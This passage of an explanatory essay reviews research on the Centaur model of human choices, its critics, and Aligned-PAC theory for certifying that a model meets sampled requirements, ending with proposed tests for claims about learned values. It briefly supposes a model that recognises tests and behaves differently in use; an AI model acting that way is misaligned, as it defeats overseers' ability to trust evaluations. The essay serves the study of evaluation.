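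The researchers kept back 10 percent of participants for testing. Before each choice, the model reads the instructions and everything that has happened to the participant so far, then gives each possible choice a probability. Its score is

average of −ln(probability given to the choice the person made)

Lower scores are better. Random guessing scores 0.69 with two options and 1.10 with three. The researchers compared Centaur with the original Llama and with psychologists' specialized models of each task:

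| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in known experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Known task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot machines with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64 percent, compared with 57 percent for the specialized models. It beat them in all but one experiment.

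The last three rows concern experiments outside the training data. The new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets but kept the structure of the task. The training data included slot-machine tasks with two options and with more than three, so using three options was a modest change. Logical reasoning was a bigger change, because the researchers had deliberately left all studies of it out of the training data. Centaur had therefore learned something that carried over to new tasks. But in tests like these, the model sees the participant's earlier choices, which can be strong clues to the next one.

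### Changing the instructions

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested how much Centaur depends on knowing what the task is. An earlier study, *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, had removed crucial information from the instructions, and Centaur still did much better than the specialized models. But it might have worked out the task from the remaining text, so Liu and Ding made more drastic changes. They used the four tasks on which Centaur predicted people best, and altered the text in three ways:

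- They deleted the instructions and kept the record of trials.
- They deleted everything except the participant's key presses.
- They replaced the instructions with a command to output the letter J every time a choice was due, whatever the rest of the text said.

A model that obeyed the command would predict people's real choices very badly. Yet Centaur beat the specialized models on all four tasks, whether it was given the command or no instructions. Given only the key presses, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial patterns, such as whether people tend to repeat a choice or alternate.

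The result with key presses is the most informative because nothing in that text describes the task. On those two tasks, Centaur could beat the specialized models without information about what people were choosing between. The other results are less conclusive. The record of trials still includes options and payoffs, from which a reader could often guess the task. It also includes participants pressing keys other than J, so a good predictor would soon infer that they were ignoring the command. Centaur did significantly worse with every altered text than with the original. This suggests that it uses the instructions, although Liu and Ding point out that the original may have helped simply by resembling the training data.

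In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who was not involved in either study, said that tests on four tasks do not refute the broader research program but do shift the burden of proof. A fairer test would also give people the changed instructions. If people's choices change and the model's predictions change in the same way, the model is using the instructions much as people do.

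### Predicting a choice and simulating a person

A model can predict each next choice well and still behave very differently from a person when it runs on its own. Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines 100 times. Machine A pays more often at first, but the payoffs swap after 50 rounds. The person chooses A every time until a few rounds after the swap, then switches to B for good. A model that always predicts a repeat of the person's last choice gets 98 of the last 99 choices right, missing only the switch. But when it runs on its own, it repeats its first choice and never switches.

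The model has learned that people usually repeat their last choice, but nothing about why they stop. This matters when it simulates a person, because it then has to make every choice itself. If it repeats its last choice with probability 98/99, the value that best fits the data, it has only about a 10 percent chance of switching within ten rounds of the swap. In more than a third of runs, it never switches.

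Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, used a similar task to test Centaur. For this part of the study, they generated choices with a standard formula for learning from rewards instead of using human data. Centaur predicted these choices better than Llama did. But when each model made its own choices, Llama behaved more like the formula. Centaur reacted more weakly to the swap, and in some of its 32 runs it kept choosing the same machine to the end.

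The second task was the horizon task, in which people choose between two machines either once or six times. With six choices left, people more often try the machine that looks worse, because they have time to use what they find out. Centaur predicted human choices about as well as the specialized model, but Centaur's own choices did not show this effect.

Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play the horizon task by itself and reported a good match with people. It earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. Their statistical test counted average scores within 3 points of each other as equivalent, which is lenient because people's scores had a standard deviation of only 2.9. The two studies also measured different things, and a player can earn about as many points as people do without adjusting to the number of choices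 left.

Binz and colleagues also looked beyond averages in their simulations of the two-step task, where some people repeat choices that were rewarded and others use what they know about where each first choice leads. Centaur's simulated players included both types and mixtures of the two. Centaur also predicted responses in economic games, and it was right 64 percent of the time about people but only 35 percent of the time about an artificial player, much as human participants had been.

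Namazova and colleagues also used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data. Participants have to discover a sorting rule, such as matching by color, and notice when it changes without warning. Centaur was worse than the specialized model at both predicting and simulating people. It kept using old rules and stopped using correct ones far more often than people do.

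### Memory and reaction time

A model can predict many of people's choices without sharing their limits, which are part of how people behave. According to University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. A related critique, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argues that it lacks the most basic constraints on human thought, so simple changes to an experiment or absurd instructions can make it behave in "wildly implausible" ways.

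Psych-101 includes experiments in which people try to repeat lists of digits, so Centaur could learn how often people forget lists of those lengths. But nothing in its design makes it forget, since attention can reach any part of the text it is reading. *CogBattery* (2026) found that language models repeated 75 percent of nine-digit lists correctly, compared with 33 percent for people. But the models repeated only 61 percent of three-digit lists correctly in reverse order, compared with 96 percent for people. These figures show that different tasks are difficult for models than for people, but they do not measure the models' memory capacity, because the lists stayed visible to them.

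Binz and colleagues had offered indirect evidence about response times. People usually take longer over choices they are less certain about, and the uncertainty in Centaur's predictions explained 87 percent of the variation in people's response times, compared with 75 percent for Llama. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object that this adds little, because any model that predicted people's choices perfectly would have the same uncertainty as people. Predicting response times this way would not show how long the model itself takes, or why.

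These differences matter for only some claims about values. A model with perfect recall might predict people's verdicts on one-paragraph cases very well, but it could mispredict their verdicts on a dispute that lasts for months if those verdicts depend on promises people have half forgotten.

### Reaching a similar score another way

Da Pelo and colleagues also tried to show that a system without human-like mechanisms can match people's choices about as well as Centaur does. They gave a file about the rewards in the two-step task to five general-purpose language models that had not been trained on Psych-101. For each of 300 human decisions, they collected 150 answers from each model and used the share that matched the person's choice as the model's probability for that choice. The models scored between 0.54 and 0.58. Centaur had scored 0.51 on its version of the task, and the specialized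 model 0.61.

The comparison is rough, because Binz and colleagues read the probabilities directly from Centaur. A bigger problem is that the original scores may depend heavily on information that no participant had. The file included the current round's reward, which people had not seen when they chose. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed it in a control test, the two models they retested scored 0.67 and 0.69, almost the same as random guessing. The substitutes are themselves large language models, and whether such systems have anything like human cognition is part of the dispute.

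*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) provides simpler evidence that very different networks can get similar scores. It reports results for much smaller models fine-tuned on the same kind of data. In one digit-memory experiment, a model with 0.6 billion weights scored 0.60, and one with 14 billion scored 0.57.

Some critics object that even perfect prediction would not explain how people think. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur leads toward a unified model of behavior without cognition, and van Rooij and Guest call such systems decoys. Da Pelo and colleagues gave Centaur 0.96 out of 1 for matching human performance on the two-step task, but only 0.17 for using the mechanisms in psychologists' theories. They based the low score on Centaur's design, such as the fact that its weights stay fixed during the task, rather than on a search of its internal activity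 for those mechanisms. The objection applies to the claim that Centaur thinks as people do, but Centaur could predict their choices whether or not that claim is true.

Binz has been more cautious in public than the paper, which says that Centaur can simulate behavior in any experiment that words can describe. Binz told BBC Science Focus, in *This ‘digital brain’ could soon simulate ethically forbidden experiments*, that Centaur can do well in completely new experiments but that "there are no guarantees on that", so users have to check each case. Binz also said the team plans to add processes such as forgetting and specific types of memory. Namazova and colleagues thank Binz for feedback on how to use and evaluate the model. Live Science asked the Centaur team about Liu and Ding's findings but had received no response by publication.

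### Drawing whole requirements at random

Checking case by case says little about the next case unless the cases checked are a fair sample. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, build a theory on this idea, called Aligned-PAC learning. Ordinary PAC learning draws single examples from one source and measures one kind of error. Aligned-PAC draws whole requirements, each of which has

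- a loss ℓ, which measures how badly the model does on a case,
- a source of cases D,
- a threshold τ, the highest average loss that is acceptable.

The aim is to find a model h with a low probability of violating a randomly drawn requirement:

Pr[ average of ℓ(h, x) over cases x from D > τ ]

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's main example is a self-driving car that learns by imitating human drivers. Suppose one situation in 10,000 is a hazard. Model A has an average loss of 0.100 on ordinary roads and 0.5 on hazards. Model B has 0.101 on ordinary roads and zero on hazards. Over all situations, A's average is about 0.1000 and B's is about 0.1010, so A looks better even though it does much worse on hazards.

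Aligned-PAC makes avoiding hazards a separate requirement with its own supply of hazardous cases, so the rarity of these cases on real roads does not matter. Once a model drives well enough on ordinary roads, driving even better there cannot make up for hitting a pedestrian.

If each of Centaur's experiments counts as a requirement, new participants provide more examples of an old requirement, while a new experiment adds a new one. If a model passes three new experiments drawn at random, and each test is perfectly accurate, we can rule out only failure rates above 63 percent with 95 percent confidence. Ruling out rates above 5 percent takes 59 passes. Even the 63 percent limit would be unjustified for Centaur, because the researchers chose the new experiments deliberately, not at random.

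### Estimating the gap

A model may satisfy the requirements it trained on and fail others. To measure the difference, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give each requirement a violation score. The score is zero if the average loss is within the threshold, and otherwise the square of the excess. All losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1. The misalignment gap is

average violation over all requirements − average violation over the training requirements

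A small gap is reassuring only if the violations in training are small too, since a model that fails everything equally badly has a gap of zero.

The simple way to estimate the gap is to draw N new requirements, draw N times from the training requirements, and test the model on k fresh examples for each draw. To get within ε of the true gap with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to take

N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε² and k = 1/ε, both rounded up

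With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, N is 3,506 and k is 10. The test therefore needs 3,506 fresh requirements and 2 × 3,506 × 10 = 70,120 examples.

The formula allows for two kinds of error. One comes from which requirements happen to be drawn, and it shrinks as N grows. The other comes from judging each requirement on only a few examples. Suppose a model fails half the time on a requirement with a threshold of exactly 0.5. Its true violation is zero, but in ten examples it will sometimes fail six or seven times by chance. Samples with fewer failures do not offset these, because a violation score cannot go below zero, so the expected score is 0.0125. Drawing more requirements of this kind will not remove the bias, but using more examples for each will reduce it.

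An accuracy of 0.1 is also coarser than it sounds, because the violations are squared. A model that misses every new requirement by 0.3 has an average squared violation of 0.09, so if it met all its training requirements, the estimate might not distinguish it from a perfect model. Reducing ε to 0.01 would take about 350,000 new requirements and 70 million examples.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a second method, which checks many requirements with a few examples each and a few requirements with many. As ε shrinks, the number of examples it needs grows as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε³ for the simple method. They prove that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from constant factors. But the constants are large. With the settings used in the proof, the second method needs about 4 million examples for ε = 0.1, and it needs fewer than the simple method only when ε is below roughly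 0.0015.

### Certifying that few requirements fail

It takes far less data to show that serious failures are uncommon than to measure the gap. Suppose developers want 95 percent confidence that the model misses at most 5 percent of requirements by more than a margin γ of 0.1. They draw n requirements, test each on k examples, and accept the model only if its measured loss is within the threshold every time. With ε now standing for the tolerated share of failures, it is enough to take

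k = ln 2 / (2γ²) and n = 2 ln(1/δ) / ε, both rounded up

This gives 35 examples for each of 120 requirements, or 4,200 in total.

If the model truly misses a requirement by more than 0.1, a check using 35 examples will detect the failure at least half the time. If the model misses more than 5 percent of requirements by that much, each check of a randomly chosen requirement has at least a 2.5 percent chance of detecting a failure. The chance that all 120 checks pass is then at most 0.975^120, or just under 5 percent.

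The test can easily reject a good model, so in practice a model has to do much better than the thresholds require. If every requirement allows a 20 percent error rate and the model's true rate is 10 percent on all of them, it has about a 2 percent chance of failing each check by making more than seven mistakes in 35 examples. With 120 requirements, its chance of passing every check is only about 9 percent. A model with a true error rate of 5 percent passes them all about 97 percent of the time.

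A margin of 0.1 may also be far too generous. If an assistant is allowed to reveal a secret in at most 1 percent of conversations, the requirement counts as missed under the certificate only when the rate exceeds 11 percent. A margin of 0.01 needs 3,466 examples per requirement, or about 416,000 in total. Even then, up to 5 percent of requirements may fail by more than the margin, and they could be the most important ones.

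The guarantee applies only if developers stopped changing the model before they drew the test requirements. If they use the failures to improve it, they need new requirements for the next test. The theorem also assumes that the model behaves in use as it did on the test cases. If it can recognize a test and behaves differently outside one, passing is weak evidence of what it will do in use.

### What Aligned-PAC leaves open

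These guarantees depend on the collection of requirements that developers draw from. If no requirement concerns animals, a model can pass every test and still be indifferent to animal suffering. Adding a thousand near-copies of existing requirements would not fix this. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI could propose requirements and look for missing ones, but warn that it might share blind spots with the model under test. People would also have to decide how often each kind of requirement is drawn, which amounts to deciding how much it matters.

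It is also not known how many requirements a model must train on before success carries over to unseen ones. The formulas above apply only to testing a finished model. For a finite class of rules, the earlier counting argument for single examples also works for requirements. With the judge's 3.5 billion rules of required and ruled-out features, satisfying about 500 random requirements would be enough to make it 95 percent likely that the learned rule satisfies at least 95 percent of all requirements. This assumes that the learner can measure its average loss on each requirement exactly. For a large neural network, such bounds are usually too loose to be useful.

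Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a method for satisfying the training requirements. It repeatedly trains a model, then gives more weight to the requirements that model handles badly before training the next. The final system picks one of these models at random each time someone uses it. The proof assumes that a single model could satisfy every requirement with some slack, and that training always comes close to the best model for the current weights. With 100 requirements and a net slack of 0.1, the proof's bound is about 24,000 rounds of training, although fewer might be enough. For human values, the first assumption can fail because different people's requirements can conflict.

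### Tests for a claim about learned values

To test the earlier claim that a language model can predict the majority verdict of Canadian adults on at least 95 percent of new conflicts at work, testers should first measure the accuracy of much simpler methods. If most adults permit the act in 90 percent of the conflicts, a program that always answers "permitted" is right 90 percent of the time. Testers should also delete the description of each conflict and see how far the model's score falls. If it barely falls, the model is predicting the verdicts from something else, such as the order of the questions.

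The test then needs pairs of cases that differ in a single fact. For example, an employee reads a colleague's messages with permission in one version and without it in the other. People judge both versions, and the model's verdict should change where theirs does. Changing a name or rewording a sentence should not change its verdict if it doesn't change theirs. Some pairs should separate rules that fit the training data equally well, as the boxing match separates harm from lack of consent. Testers can also change the instructions, for instance by asking for the verdict under a particular company's rules, and compare the model's answers with those of people given the same instructions.

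To find out whether success extends to new kinds of conflict, developers have to keep some kinds out of training entirely. People who have not seen the training data should write the test requirements, and testers should draw from them at random after the developers have finished the model. For the certificate above, that means 120 requirements with 35 cases each, perhaps covering pay, privacy and credit for shared work.

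To support a claim that the model acts on these values, testers need a further test in which it makes the decisions. They could put it in charge of shifts and complaints in a simulated office for a year and include its past decisions in the record it reads. A slight tendency to side with whoever complained last might hardly affect its score on separate cases, but over a year everyone in the office could learn that complaining works.

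Testers should also examine the options the model rates highest. If a planner will use the model to choose among 10,000 plans, people should judge the 50 highest-rated plans and 50 picked at random. If they approve of 49 of the random plans but only 30 of the top ones, the model is unsafe to use for choosing plans, however well it predicts their verdicts on ordinary plans.
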